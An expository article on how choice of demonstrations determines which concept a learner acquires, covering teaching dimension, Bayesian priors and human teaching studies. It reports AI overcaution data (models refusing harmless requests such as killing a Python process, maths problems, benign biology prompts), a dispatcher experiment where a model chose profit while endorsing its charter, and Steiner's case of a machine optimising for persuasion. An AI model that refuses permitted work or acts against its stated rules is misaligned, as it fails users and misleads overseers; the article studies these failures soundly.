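# How the choice of demonstrations determines which concept an AI learns

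## Why a few examples leave the concept open

Concept learning is working out a general rule from particular examples. Children do it when they learn the word "dog", and AI systems do it when a developer gives them sample requests with good answers but does not state the rule behind the answers. Each example is a demonstration, which is either a labelled case, such as an email marked as spam, or a piece of behaviour to imitate. The concept is the rule or category the teacher wants the examples to convey. It divides all possible cases into members and non-members, including cases nobody has thought of yet.

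The examples cover only a few of those cases. Many rules agree on these few and disagree elsewhere, so choosing between them requires something besides the examples. Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in 1954 with the invented colour "grue". In Chart's version (*The New Riddle of Induction*, 1997), a thing is grue if it is green and first observed before January 1, 2000, or blue and first observed on or after that date. Every emerald observed by the end of 1999 was therefore both green and grue. The date has since passed and new emeralds are still green, but moving the date to 2100 restores the puzzle, and observing more emeralds won't remove it.

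The idea that emeralds will turn out to be blue is far-fetched. The rival rules that fit an AI system's examples are often much more plausible, and a developer may not notice that they exist.

### Harm and alarming words

Suppose a developer wants a language model, an AI system that produces text, to refuse harmful requests. She collects harmful requests, which happen to be full of words like "kill" and "steal", and labels them "refuse". She also collects everyday questions about cooking and spreadsheets and labels them "answer". Her set contains no harmful requests without such words and no harmless requests with them.

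| Request | Harm | Wording | Her label | "Refuse harm" | "Refuse alarming words" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a person? | harmful | alarming | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| How do I boil an egg? | harmless | plain | answer | answer | answer |
| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | alarming | none | answer | refuse |
| Write to my neighbour as her bank and ask for her PIN. | harmful | plain | none | refuse | answer |

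Her examples are confounded because harm and alarming wording always occur together, so either could explain the labels. Both rules in the table fit all her examples but give different labels for the request about the Python process (a running computer program). That request is a disambiguating example, one on which the remaining hypotheses disagree. If she adds it with the label "answer", she rules out "refuse alarming words".

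A learner's hypothesis space is the set of concepts it can consider. Its version space is the subset that is consistent with every example so far, and each new example eliminates the concepts that conflict with it. The idea of a version space goes back to *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which describes a method for finding all the rules that fit a set of positive and negative examples.

How much one example achieves depends on the size of the hypothesis space. If the learner can only consider the two rules in the table, the Python request settles the matter. But suppose it can consider every way of assigning "refuse" or "answer" to the four kinds of request. There are sixteen. The developer's original set leaves four of them: refuse harm, refuse alarming words, refuse anything with either feature, and refuse only what has both. The Python request removes two, and "refuse only what is both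 harmful and alarming" is still standing next to the rule she wants. It takes the letter to the neighbour, with the label "refuse", to get rid of it. (Learning theorists measure how many well-chosen examples the hardest concept in a class needs, and call the number its teaching dimension.)

Ten thousand more requests of the first two kinds would not have helped. Testing on requests from the same collection would not have exposed the problem either, because both rules score perfectly on them. Machine learning researchers usually call this *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training process that can produce many different models with equally good test results, and argues that a process sensitive only to those results will return an arbitrary one of them. The differences between the models then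 appear after release.

A disambiguating example need not be a boundary example, which lies close to the line between members and non-members of a concept. A question about which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed is a boundary example for harm, since the same answer serves a careful person and a malicious one. The Python request is a typical example, plainly harmless and far from the line, but it is still useful because the wrong rule misclassifies it.

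*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 clearly safe requests that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary, along with 200 unsafe contrasts. Many of the contrasts differ by only a word or two, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". Meta's Llama 2, with its original standing instructions, refused 38% of the safe requests outright and another 21.6% in part. It would not explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", meaning too much sensitivity to particular words. However, the test measures only behaviour, and removing the standing instructions cut outright refusals to 14%, so training examples can't have been the whole cause.

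Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, came closer to running the developer's experiment. They took a version of Llama 3 that refused very little and trained it to refuse harmful requests, varying the harmless requests included in the training. One harmless set held about 22,000 general-purpose instructions from a public collection. The other held 248 requests that a language model had made by removing the harm from the harmful ones and keeping the rest of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before training, the model refused 17% of a separate set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. After training, it refused 99.85% of them with the general instructions and 59% with the matched requests.

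So a set about one-ninetieth of the size did far better, though 59% is still a poor result. But on one test of harmful requests, the share that the model failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%. Another result doesn't fit the table. After training with the general instructions, the model refused 96% of a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 1% after training with the matched requests. The problems are harmless and plainly worded, so neither "refuse harm" nor "refuse alarming words" describes what the model learned from the general instructions. A real model's hypothesis space has far more than sixteen members.

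Newer models vary in how often they refuse benign requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest rates of any recent model. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology research prompts, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% of the benign ones, though that figure comes from twelve prompts, each tried five times. The figure alone doesn't show whether the model had learned the wrong rule or its developer had chosen to be strict about biology.

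### What the learner believed beforehand

When several hypotheses fit, the learner's prior matters: how plausible it finds each hypothesis before it sees any example. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation. The probability of a hypothesis after the examples is its prior probability, multiplied by the probability of those examples if the hypothesis were true, and divided by the same product summed over all the hypotheses in the space:

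P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / Σ P(D | h′) × P(h′)

Here h is one hypothesis, D is the set of examples, and the sum runs over every hypothesis h′.

Suppose a learner initially assigns 90% probability to "refuse alarming words" and 10% to "refuse harm". The developer's confounded examples are equally probable under both rules, so no number of them changes these probabilities. She then adds the Python request with the label "answer". If the learner treats labels as always correct, the probability of "refuse alarming words" drops to zero. If it assumes that one label in twenty is wrong, the new example is nineteen times as probable under "refuse harm" (0.95 against 0.05). The odds of "refuse harm" rise from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of about 68%. A second example of the same kind raises it to nearly 98%.

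Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found both effects in a large language model acting as a dispatcher who picks ships for trading runs. They first trained one copy of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both copies then learned from 8,192 demonstrations in which the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. On new cases where the two conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second went for profit 92% of the time. Because the demonstrations fit both motives equally well, the earlier documents acted as a prior and determined which motive each copy learned.

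They then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which the motives conflicted and the right answer went against the earlier documents. The charter copy's rate fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit copy's fell from 92% to 46%. An ideal Bayesian with only these two hypotheses and a small allowance for mistakes would have switched almost completely, but the profit copy did not. Bayes' rule is used here as a standard for what the evidence supports, not as a calculation that neural networks carry out.

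The worked numbers treated P(D | h) too simply. It is the probability of the examples, which covers both which requests appeared and how the developer labelled them. If the learner assumes the requests are a random sample of what users send, the absence of plainly worded harmful requests only suggests that such requests are rare. If it assumes someone chose each request to illustrate the concept, it could conclude that the concept is about alarming words. A learner that assumes the examples were drawn at random from the concept itself will favour smaller concepts as examples accumulate, which psychologists call the size principle. Learners with the same examples and the same prior can therefore learn different concepts if they make different assumptions about how the examples were selected.

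### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A language model can learn from demonstrations in two ways. With in-context learning, someone writes the demonstrations into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. The model uses them without any change to its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. With fine-tuning, a developer changes the weights by training the model further on a chosen set of examples. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare in-context learning to an open-book exam and fine-tuning to a closed-book one. Examples in a prompt stop affecting the model once the prompt is gone, whereas fine-tuning carries over to every later conversation.

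The same examples can teach a model different things depending on whether they are in its prompt or used to fine-tune it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. They then tested the model in the other direction, from description to name. With the sentences in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on them, it was wrong nearly every time, because it had picked up a pattern in where names go and always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence.

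Putting examples in the prompt isn't always better than fine-tuning on them. Ghosh and colleagues used both methods to teach 18 open models artificial languages, which have a grammar but no meaning, from up to 1,024 sample strings. Fine-tuned models were better at telling new strings of the language from ungrammatical ones. On other languages, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the other language was similar to the original. The tasks are very different (drawing inferences from facts versus recognizing syntax), which probably explains much of the disagreement.

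Companies that sell access to models warn customers about confounded prompts, though in different terms. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends examples that cover edge cases and vary enough to keep the model from picking up "unintended patterns". Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* gives the same warning and adds that clear instructions should always accompany examples. In Bayesian terms, an instruction shifts the prior, so a developer who writes "refuse requests that would cause harm, whatever words they use" needs less evidence from her examples.

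### Examples of good outcomes

Instructions help less when nobody can write the rule down. People can recognize a good outcome in many particular cases without being able to define one. Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), has argued that giving an AI system those cases and letting it find the definition would fail. He imagines a machine that builds a detailed predictive model of the world, looks for what the labelled examples have in common, and steers the world towards more of that. The people who chose the examples see them as a definition of what is good, but the machine treats them as data, which a great many other concepts fit about as well.

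Some of those concepts include accidental features of the examples, just as an image classifier can learn to treat the grass behind a dog as part of being a dog. Others leave out something people care about that never varied in the examples, or use a level of detail at which no human thinks. Steiner's most awkward candidate is the literally correct explanation of the data, which is that humans selected these cases. A machine that learns the concept "what humans would select" has reason to produce persuasive outcomes instead of good ones. It is hard to think of an example that would rule this concept out, because any case that people include as good is also a case that people selected.

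Steiner's argument shows that the examples don't determine the concept. Whether a given machine would settle on a bad one depends on its prior. Language models have read an enormous amount of human writing and may well already have something like our concepts, but a model can have a concept without acting on it. In the dispatcher experiment, after the 164 contrary demonstrations, the charter copy mostly chose profit, even though it could still describe the charter in conversation and endorsed it about as often as before. Steiner suggests that the machine should reason about what the people giving the examples meant by them, which again depends on how it thinks those people chose the examples.

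Some proposals would specify an AI's values through a collection of decided cases, much as courts rely on precedent. *Case Repositories* (Feng et al., 2023) describes a process in which experts, the public and language models assemble such a collection. But past decisions can support several rules equally well, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) points out, and a judge then chooses among them on grounds of justice, policy or principle.

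## The fewest examples that can identify a rule

Some sets of examples are consistent with only one rule in a learner's hypothesis space. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) asked how small such a set can be when a teacher who knows the rule picks the examples. In their model, the learner may adopt any rule in its hypothesis space that agrees with every label, so the examples must rule out every rule except the correct one.

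Goldman and Kearns require the teacher's examples to work for every consistent learner, including one that uses only the labels and infers nothing from her choice of cases. This prevents what learning theorists call collusion, where the teacher and the learner agree on a code in advance. For example, they could number the concepts and the cases, and the teacher could show case 17 to mean concept 17. One example would then be enough to identify any concept, but the learner wouldn't need its label.

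Let C be the hypothesis space. A set T of labelled examples is a teaching set for a concept c if c is the only concept in C that is consistent with T. Each concept has a smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of C is the size of that set for the hardest concept:

TD(C) = max over c in C of min { |T| : T is a teaching set for c in C }

In the sixteen-rule version of the refusal problem, the teaching dimension is four. For each of the four kinds of request, some rival rule differs from the right one only on that kind, so the developer needs to show an example of each.

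Identifying a rule often takes fewer examples when the hypothesis space is smaller. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) uses the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the eleven rules that accept every number from some threshold up (a threshold of 11 accepts none). To teach "9 and up", the teacher labels 8 as a non-member and 9 as a member, and no other rule fits both labels. Labelling 1 and 10 instead would leave nine possible rules.

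### A rule with three conditions

A conjunction is a rule whose conditions must all hold. Goldman and Kearns work through the conjunction "not v1, and v2, and v5", which is defined over five yes-or-no variables. Suppose the variables record whether an email's sender is in the user's contacts (v1) and whether the email contains a link (v2), arrived at night (v3), has an attachment (v4) and asks for a password (v5). The rule then flags an email as a scam if it comes from someone outside the user's contacts, contains a link and asks for a password.

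A conjunction can require each of five features to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. Five examples are enough to identify the right one.

| Email | Description | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01001 | unknown sender, link, password request | scam | 32 |
| 01111 | the same, but at night and with an attachment | scam | 8 |
| 11001 | the first email, but from a contact | not a scam | 4 |
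| 00001 | the first email, but without a link | not a scam | 2 |
| 01000 | the first email, but without a password request | not a scam | 1 |

The first scam email eliminates every rule that conflicts with it, such as those that require a known sender. For each of the five features, a remaining rule either requires the value in this email or ignores the feature, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 rules. The second scam email reverses both irrelevant features, so it eliminates every rule that mentions the time or the attachment. Eight rules remain, which use some, all or none of the three real conditions, and the one that uses none flags every email.

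Each of the last three emails fails one condition. A rule that ignores the sender treats the first and third emails alike, so it misclassifies the third. The fourth email eliminates the rules that ignore the link, and the fifth eliminates the rule that ignores the password request.

An obviously innocent email would have eliminated far fewer rules. After the two scams, a note from a friend with no link and no password request would have eliminated only "flag everything", because the other seven rules would not flag the note.

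The same construction works for any conjunction with r relevant features out of n. It uses two positive examples and r negative ones, and Goldman and Kearns show that no smaller set can identify the rule. If every scam in the set had arrived by day, a rule that adds "and it arrived by day" would also fit. No harmless email could eliminate that rule, because it flags only emails that the right rule also flags. So the teacher needs two positive examples whenever some feature is irrelevant.

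The teacher also needs all r negatives. If she gives only r − 1, a rule made of one real condition that each negative breaks will reject all the negatives and accept all the positives, but it will lack at least one of the real conditions. The minimum is therefore r + 2. If all n features matter, one positive is enough and the minimum is n + 1, so the general answer is min(r + 2, n + 1). With twenty features there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, and the teacher can identify any of them with at most 21 examples.

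The three harmless emails are near misses, non-members that differ from a member in a single relevant feature. Patrick Winston introduced the term in his 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, which describes a program that learned about structures made of toy blocks. To teach it what an arch is, Winston gave it an arch and then the same blocks with the two uprights touching, labelled as not an arch. Only one difference could explain the label, so the program concluded that the uprights of an arch must not touch. If the counterexample had differed in several ways, the program could not have determined which difference mattered.

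The matched harmless requests in Xue and colleagues' experiment were near misses too.

### Boxes

The second construction uses ranges of numbers. Suppose temperature and humidity are measured in whole numbers, and a greenhouse is in good condition when the temperature is between 18 and 24 degrees and the humidity is between 40 and 60 percent. On a chart of temperature against humidity, this rule is a rectangle. With d measurements instead of two, it is a box in d dimensions.

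Goldman and Kearns teach a d-dimensional box with 2 + 2d examples. The teacher gives two opposite corners as positives, here (18, 40) and (24, 60). Any box that contains both corners contains everything between them, so the learner's box can't be too small. From each corner, the teacher then moves one step outside the box along each dimension separately and labels each of these points negative: (17, 40), (18, 39), (25, 60) and (24, 61). Each negative example stops one side of the learner's box from moving outwards.

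Fewer examples would not be enough. With only one positive example, a box containing just that point would also fit. Pushing one side of the box out by a single unit gives a different concept, which the teacher can rule out only with a negative example from the added slice. Slices on different sides don't overlap, so each of the 2d sides needs its own negative example.

All 2 + 2d examples lie at the boundary. A typical case such as 21 degrees and 50 percent humidity would add no information once the learner has the two corners.

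### A rule without exceptions

Some of the simplest rules take the most examples to teach. Suppose a customer-support model should answer all 1,000 questions in a catalogue. The hypothesis space contains that rule and 1,000 others, each of which excludes a different question. A demonstration in which the model answers question 5 eliminates only the rule that excludes question 5. The teacher therefore has to demonstrate an answer to every question, so the teaching dimension is 1,000, one less than the number of rules. No class with the same number of rules can have a larger teaching dimension, because a teacher never needs more than one example to eliminate each rival.

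Removing "answer everything" from the hypothesis space lowers the teaching dimension to one, because every remaining rule has exactly one exception and the teacher only has to show that exception.

Goldman and Kearns prove that the same thing happens in every class whose teaching dimension is one less than its number of concepts. In such a class, each example in the hardest concept's teaching set eliminates exactly one rival, because otherwise fewer examples would be enough. All the other rivals agree with the hardest concept on that example, so once the hardest concept is removed from the class, the same example with the opposite label identifies the one rival that disagreed.

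A developer who wants her examples to exclude every possible hidden exception faces the harder of these two tasks. Rules made of alternatives ("flag it if A and B hold, or if C holds") are similarly hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns show that a few examples can teach some of these rules, but only if the learner already knows how many alternatives there are. Without that knowledge, a few examples can force the learner to include an alternative but can't stop it from adding others.

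The catalogue requires so many examples partly because the model of teaching requires the learner to identify the rule exactly. A learner that wrongly treats one question as an exception still answers about 99.9% of the catalogue correctly. Theories of learning from random examples usually tolerate such small errors, and they measure the difficulty of a class by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of cases that its concepts can label in every possible way. This class has a VC dimension of one, because no rule in it has two exceptions, so by this measure it is very easy to learn. Goldman and Kearns also give classes with a large VC dimension and a teaching dimension of one, so in general neither number limits the other.

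### Finding the smallest set

A teacher who can list all the rival concepts still has to find a small set of examples that eliminates them. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the smallest such set is equivalent to minimum set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every object on a list. Here the objects are the rivals, and each possible example corresponds to the set of rivals that label it incorrectly. A teaching set is a choice of examples that covers all the rivals.

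Minimum set cover is NP-hard, meaning that nobody has a method that solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The teaching version remains NP-hard even when each case belongs to at most three concepts. But the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds whichever example eliminates the most remaining rivals, is a good shortcut. Vašek Chvátal proved in 1979 that the resulting set is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum size. With 1,000 rivals, it is at most about seven and a half times the minimum.

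Conjunctions and boxes avoid this difficulty because the teacher can tell from their structure which examples to use. But structure doesn't always help. *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) proves that the teaching dimension of rules built with "and" and "or" but without "not" can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. It also shows that computing even the length of the shortest teaching sequence for a region bounded by two flat surfaces is NP-hard.

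### A learner that expects help

Most people would not need to see all 1,000 questions. After one demonstration of the model answering a question, they might reason that a helpful teacher would have shown them the exception if there were one. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) turns this reasoning into two general methods that don't require a code for each class.

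The first is recursive teaching. It sets aside the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, finds new teaching sets for the remaining concepts, which now need to be distinguished only from one another, and repeats until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used. In the catalogue, the 1,000 rules with an exception go first, with one example each. "Answer everything" is then alone and needs no examples, so the dimension is one.

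The minimum for a conjunction is two examples, however many features there are. The process sets aside the rules with the fewest conditions first, so by the time it reaches the scam rule, every rule with fewer than three conditions is gone. That includes seven of the eight rules left by the two scam emails, so only the right rule remains and the teacher no longer needs the near misses. In effect, the learner assumes that she wouldn't have made both senders unknown if the sender didn't matter.

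(Zilles and colleagues give a classic teaching dimension of 2ⁿ for conjunctions over n features, much more than n + 1. They include the rule that flags nothing, which Goldman and Kearns leave out, and a teacher can only establish that rule by going through every possible email.)

The second method, subset teaching, shortens the ordinary teaching sets. If part of a concept's teaching set doesn't occur in any other concept's set, that part alone can identify the concept, and the process repeats with the shortened sets. For example, suppose a courier adds a surcharge to all parcels, to medium and large ones, to large ones only, or to none. An ordinary teaching set for "medium and large" is "small: no" and "medium: yes". Only this rule's teaching set includes "small: no", so a learner that knows the method can identify the rule from that example alone, even though the example is also consistent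 with two other rules.

This makes the learner easy to mislead. By the same logic, "large: yes" on its own means "large only". If the learner receives both "small: no" and "large: yes", each true example points to a different rule, and both rules fit both examples. Recursive teaching doesn't have this weakness, since further true examples never change the learner's conclusion.

Under subset teaching, removing a concept can also make a class harder to teach, the reverse of what happened with the catalogue. For example, the class of concepts that contain exactly one or two of five items needs up to four examples. If the concept that contains nothing is added, two are enough. Zilles and colleagues explain that a cooperative teacher mainly distinguishes a concept from its nearest neighbours. Without an important neighbour, the learner can't tell which distinction an example is meant to show.

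Recursive teaching is also linked to learning from random examples. Lunjia Hu and others proved in 2017 that a class with VC dimension d has a recursive teaching dimension of at most a constant times d². Many researchers suspect that a constant times d is enough. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) supports this with a family of classes that need at most 2d + 2 examples.

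*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar bound for a related task. One party receives a labelled sample and passes on a small part of it, and a second party has to recover all the other labels. About d² examples and a short message are always enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof. As in recursive teaching, the second party needs so few examples because it knows how the first party chose them.

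Psychologists' Bayesian models of teaching express the same expectation of help in probabilities.

### A learner whose method is known

The teacher can also use fewer examples if she knows how the learner chooses among the concepts that fit. In the greenhouse, four of the six examples only stop the learner from adopting a box that is too large. If she knows that it always adopts the smallest box that fits, the two corners are enough. If she has to choose from an existing sample that doesn't include the corners, she needs at most four positive examples, one for each side. Cai and colleagues note that these determine the smallest rectangle around all the positives.

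When the threshold can be any real number, knowing how the learner chooses among the rules that fit the examples can make an otherwise unteachable threshold teachable. However many examples the teacher gives, there is a gap between the highest non-member and the lowest member, and every threshold in the gap fits. Liu and Zhu conclude that the teaching dimension is infinite for a learner that is only required to be consistent with the examples. A support vector machine, however, chooses the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example on each side. The teacher can place one example on each side of the threshold at equal distances, and the machine will put its boundary exactly halfway between them.

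Two examples are enough to identify a flat surface in any number of dimensions, as Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. The surface must cross the line between the two points at its midpoint and at a right angle. Classifiers of this kind have a VC dimension of d + 1 in d dimensions, so learning them from random examples gets harder as dimensions are added.

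The distance between the two points makes no difference to this learner. For a threshold of 0.3, it learns as well from 0.1 and 0.5 as from 0.29 and 0.31, so typical examples are as good as boundary examples. But a learner that could pick any threshold consistent with the examples might be off by as much as 0.2 with the first pair and by only 0.01 with the second. A close pair is therefore safer when the teacher isn't sure how the learner works, although people who teach a machine often start with extreme cases. A consistent learner needs about 1,000 random examples between 0 and 1 to get within roughly 0.001 of the threshold, but only around ten if it can choose which cases to ask about.

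A learner's initial bias also affects how many examples it needs. Liu and Zhu calculate the minimum number needed to teach a support vector machine an exact set of weights, rather than just the right boundary. For a machine whose boundary must pass through the origin, the minimum is λ‖w‖², rounded up, where ‖w‖ is the length of the target weight vector and λ is how strongly training penalises large weights. This penalty works like a prior, and a stronger one takes more examples to overcome.

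A teacher who is wrong about the learner can choose an example that teaches the wrong rule. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who wants to teach a slope of 1 to a learner that fits a straight line through the origin but favours shallow slopes. Given the point (x, y), the learner arrives at the slope xy / (x² + λ), where λ is again the strength of the preference. The teacher believes that λ is 1, so she gives the point (1, 2), which would then produce a slope of 1, although the true line passes through (1, 1). But λ is actually 2, so the learner arrives at a slope of 2/3. The point (1, 3) would have produced the correct slope.

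### When the teacher does not know the learner

These constructions rely on knowledge that a developer seldom has. She can't list the rules that a neural network might learn from her examples, and she doesn't know which of them it is more likely to learn. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) proves that a teacher who doesn't know the hypothesis space and can't interact with the learner does no better than one who provides random examples. The catalogue suggests why. If every rule with a single exception might be in the space, any question the teacher leaves out could be the exception, so she has no reason to leave out one question rather than another.

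Neither a learner that expects help nor a known algorithm solves this problem. Recursive teaching requires more knowledge than the original model, because the teacher and the learner must arrive at the same order of concepts. It also requires a learner that considers why it was given these examples. Zhu and colleagues point out that standard learning algorithms usually treat their training data as a random sample, even when a teacher has picked it carefully. The two-point lesson depends on knowing exactly how the learner chooses a boundary, and nobody has a comparably simple description of how a large neural network chooses among rules.

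A more convincing answer is to let the teacher interact with the learner. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that such a teacher can efficiently find a set of examples that comes close to the best one, without knowing the hypothesis space. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher who describes examples with different features from the learner's and can't fully observe what it has learned. The teacher can still help it learn faster than it would from random examples by testing it between lessons.

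Applying this to neural networks is difficult. *Iterative Teaching by Data Hallucination* (2022) calls black-box teaching of neural networks a long-standing open challenge. The teacher doesn't know the ideal weights, so she needs another way to measure progress, and she has an enormous number of possible examples to choose from. The guarantee from Dasgupta and colleagues also assumes that the learner fits every example it receives, which real networks don't always do. The profit-trained dispatcher, for example, often kept choosing profit after demonstrations that contradicted that choice.

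The exact counts don't apply to a large language model, but the reasoning behind them is still useful, because an example can only rule out a concept that misclassifies it. A developer can guess at a likely rival, such as "refuse alarming words", and write near misses that it would get wrong, like harmless requests that contain alarming words. These near misses helped in Xue and colleagues' experiment, but the model still refused many harmless requests. Those mistakes are a good source of further examples.

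## Which examples people choose when they teach a machine

Two examples, one just on either side of the threshold, are enough to teach a single-threshold rule, but people who teach other people often start with obvious cases. Developers do something similar in curriculum learning, where they order a machine's training examples from easy to hard. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) describes an experiment that tested which approach people take when they teach a robot.

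### Teaching a robot what people can grasp

The concept was "graspable", meaning that a person can pick the object up with one hand. The 31 participants each received photographs of everyday objects, such as food, furniture and animals. They laid the photographs along a ruler from least to most graspable, with a building fixed at one end and a toothbrush at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then left the room briefly, supposedly so that the robot could study the layout without seeing the labels. This gave them reason to believe that the robot already knew where each object stood on the scale and lacked only the threshold.

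Participants then taught the robot by holding up one photograph at a time and stating its label. Khan and colleagues asked them to use as few photographs as they felt were necessary. The robot did not learn anything and only followed movement with its gaze, so every participant taught the same unresponsive student.

Two photographs from either side of the threshold would have been enough, but participants used about eight on average. None started in or near their own boundary region. Twenty started with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. When Khan and colleagues asked why, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

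The full sequences fell into three groups. Fourteen people used what Khan and colleagues call the extreme strategy, showing a clear member and a clear non-member and then working towards the boundary from both sides. Another fourteen went along the scale from one end to the other. The remaining three showed only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 participants who could talk freely to the robot, while the other 15 could say only the label. The three had explained to the robot why their objects were graspable, and may have felt that they had already given it the rule.

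Khan and colleagues conclude that people follow the curriculum principle. The evidence that people don't start at the boundary is stronger than the evidence that they move from easy to hard, because the fourteen people who went straight along the scale reached the hard cases in the middle and then returned to easy ones.

### Why clear cases can come first

Khan and colleagues suggest that the participants, perhaps without realizing it, expected the robot to notice much more than an object's place on the ruler. A toothbrush is also light, long and found in bathrooms. When it is unclear which feature matters, a learner may pick the wrong one, which is a worse mistake than slightly misplacing the threshold.

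In their model, every object has d features with values between 0 and 1, and it belongs to the concept if its first feature is at least 1/2. The teacher shows a member with the value a on this feature and a non-member with the value b. She ignores the other features, so their values are random. She tries to minimize the learner's expected error after each pair, whereas the classic theory considers only the number of examples needed to identify the rule.

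The model makes strong assumptions about the learner. The learner considers only rules that set a threshold on a single feature, in either direction. It picks one at random, with equal probability, from all the rules that fit the examples so far, and keeps it until an example contradicts it.

After one pair, the surviving thresholds on the relevant feature fill the gap between b and a. On each irrelevant feature, they fill the gap between the two objects' values on that feature. Let c be the total width of the gaps on all the irrelevant features. A rule that puts the threshold for the relevant feature at θ misclassifies a fraction |θ − 1/2| of new objects, and a rule about an irrelevant feature misclassifies half of them. Averaging over all the surviving rules gives the expected error:

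R = [(1/2 − b)² + (a − 1/2)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

For a gap of any given width, the error is lowest when a and b are equally far from 1/2, so b = 1 − a. If w is the width of the gap, the formula becomes:

R = (w² + 2c) / [4(w + c)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives w² + 2cw − 2c = 0, so w = √(c² + 2c) − c. Since a = (1 + w)/2, the best first pair is at 1 − a and

a = (√(c² + 2c) − c + 1) / 2

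With no irrelevant features, c = 0 and a = 1/2, so the teacher should start at the boundary. With ten features, nine of them irrelevant, c is about 3, because two random values between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. Then a is about 0.94, and the best first pair is close to the two extremes.

A boundary pair would work badly here because its two examples barely differ on the relevant feature. Nearly all the surviving rules would be about irrelevant features, and the learner would do no better than chance. After the extreme pair, about 23% of the surviving rules are about the relevant feature. Many of these have a poor threshold, but the expected error still falls from 50% to about 44%. This gain is small, so the teacher has to follow up with more examples.

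Later pairs should move inwards because the irrelevant features soon drop out. A rule about an irrelevant feature can survive only if the feature's random values happen to separate the members from the non-members. The chance of this is one in three after two pairs and one in 35 after four. As c shrinks, the position of the threshold becomes the main source of error. With ten features and the average value of c at each step, the formula gives this lesson:

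| Pair | Average c | Non-member at | Member at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The participants' examples moved closer to the boundary in a broadly similar way. The match is loose, though, because the curve depends on how many features the participants had in mind, and nobody knows that number.

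The result also depends on how the learner chooses among the surviving rules. A wide gap on the relevant feature leaves more rules about that feature, so the learner is more likely to pick one of them. This agrees with Bayes' rule if the learner initially considers every feature and threshold equally plausible. If the learner instead picked a surviving feature at random and then a threshold, a wide gap would no longer make the right feature more likely, and the teacher should start at the boundary.

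### Testing the explanation

If Khan and colleagues are right, people should start at the boundary when there are no irrelevant features. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016) came close to testing this in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*. Their participants taught an imaginary robot assistant which car prices were acceptable. In one version, prices ran from $10,000 to $30,000 and the limit was $19,000. The researchers told participants that the robot knew there was a limit but not what it was, and asked them to give as few examples as possible.

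Of the 38 people who chose all their own examples without any advice, 12 gave exactly the two boundary examples, that $19,000 is acceptable and $19,001 is not. In another version, the acceptable prices formed a range, and 12 of 37 people gave the minimum of four examples. About a third of people in each version therefore taught at the boundary, compared with nobody in the graspability experiment. This fits the explanation, although the boundary of a price limit is also much easier to find than the boundary of "graspable".

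Many of the others (15 of the 38 and 22 of the 37) gave too few examples to identify the rule. Some gave more than they needed, such as a price from the middle of the range. A typical example like that can still save many questions when the learner chooses what to ask. When the computer chose which prices to ask about, it needed 14 questions to find one acceptable price and 26 to identify the range. A teacher who starts with any acceptable price makes that first search unnecessary.

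The explanation also implies that clear cases should help mainly when learners don't know which feature matters. Pashler and Mozer (2012), in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, tested this on students. In one experiment, the students learned to tell tones longer than half a second from shorter ones, knowing that only length mattered. Some trained on the difficult tones from the start, while others began with an exaggerated difference that shrank as they improved. In a final test on the difficult tones, those who began with the exaggerated difference scored 67.8% and the others scored 66.1%, which was not a reliable difference.

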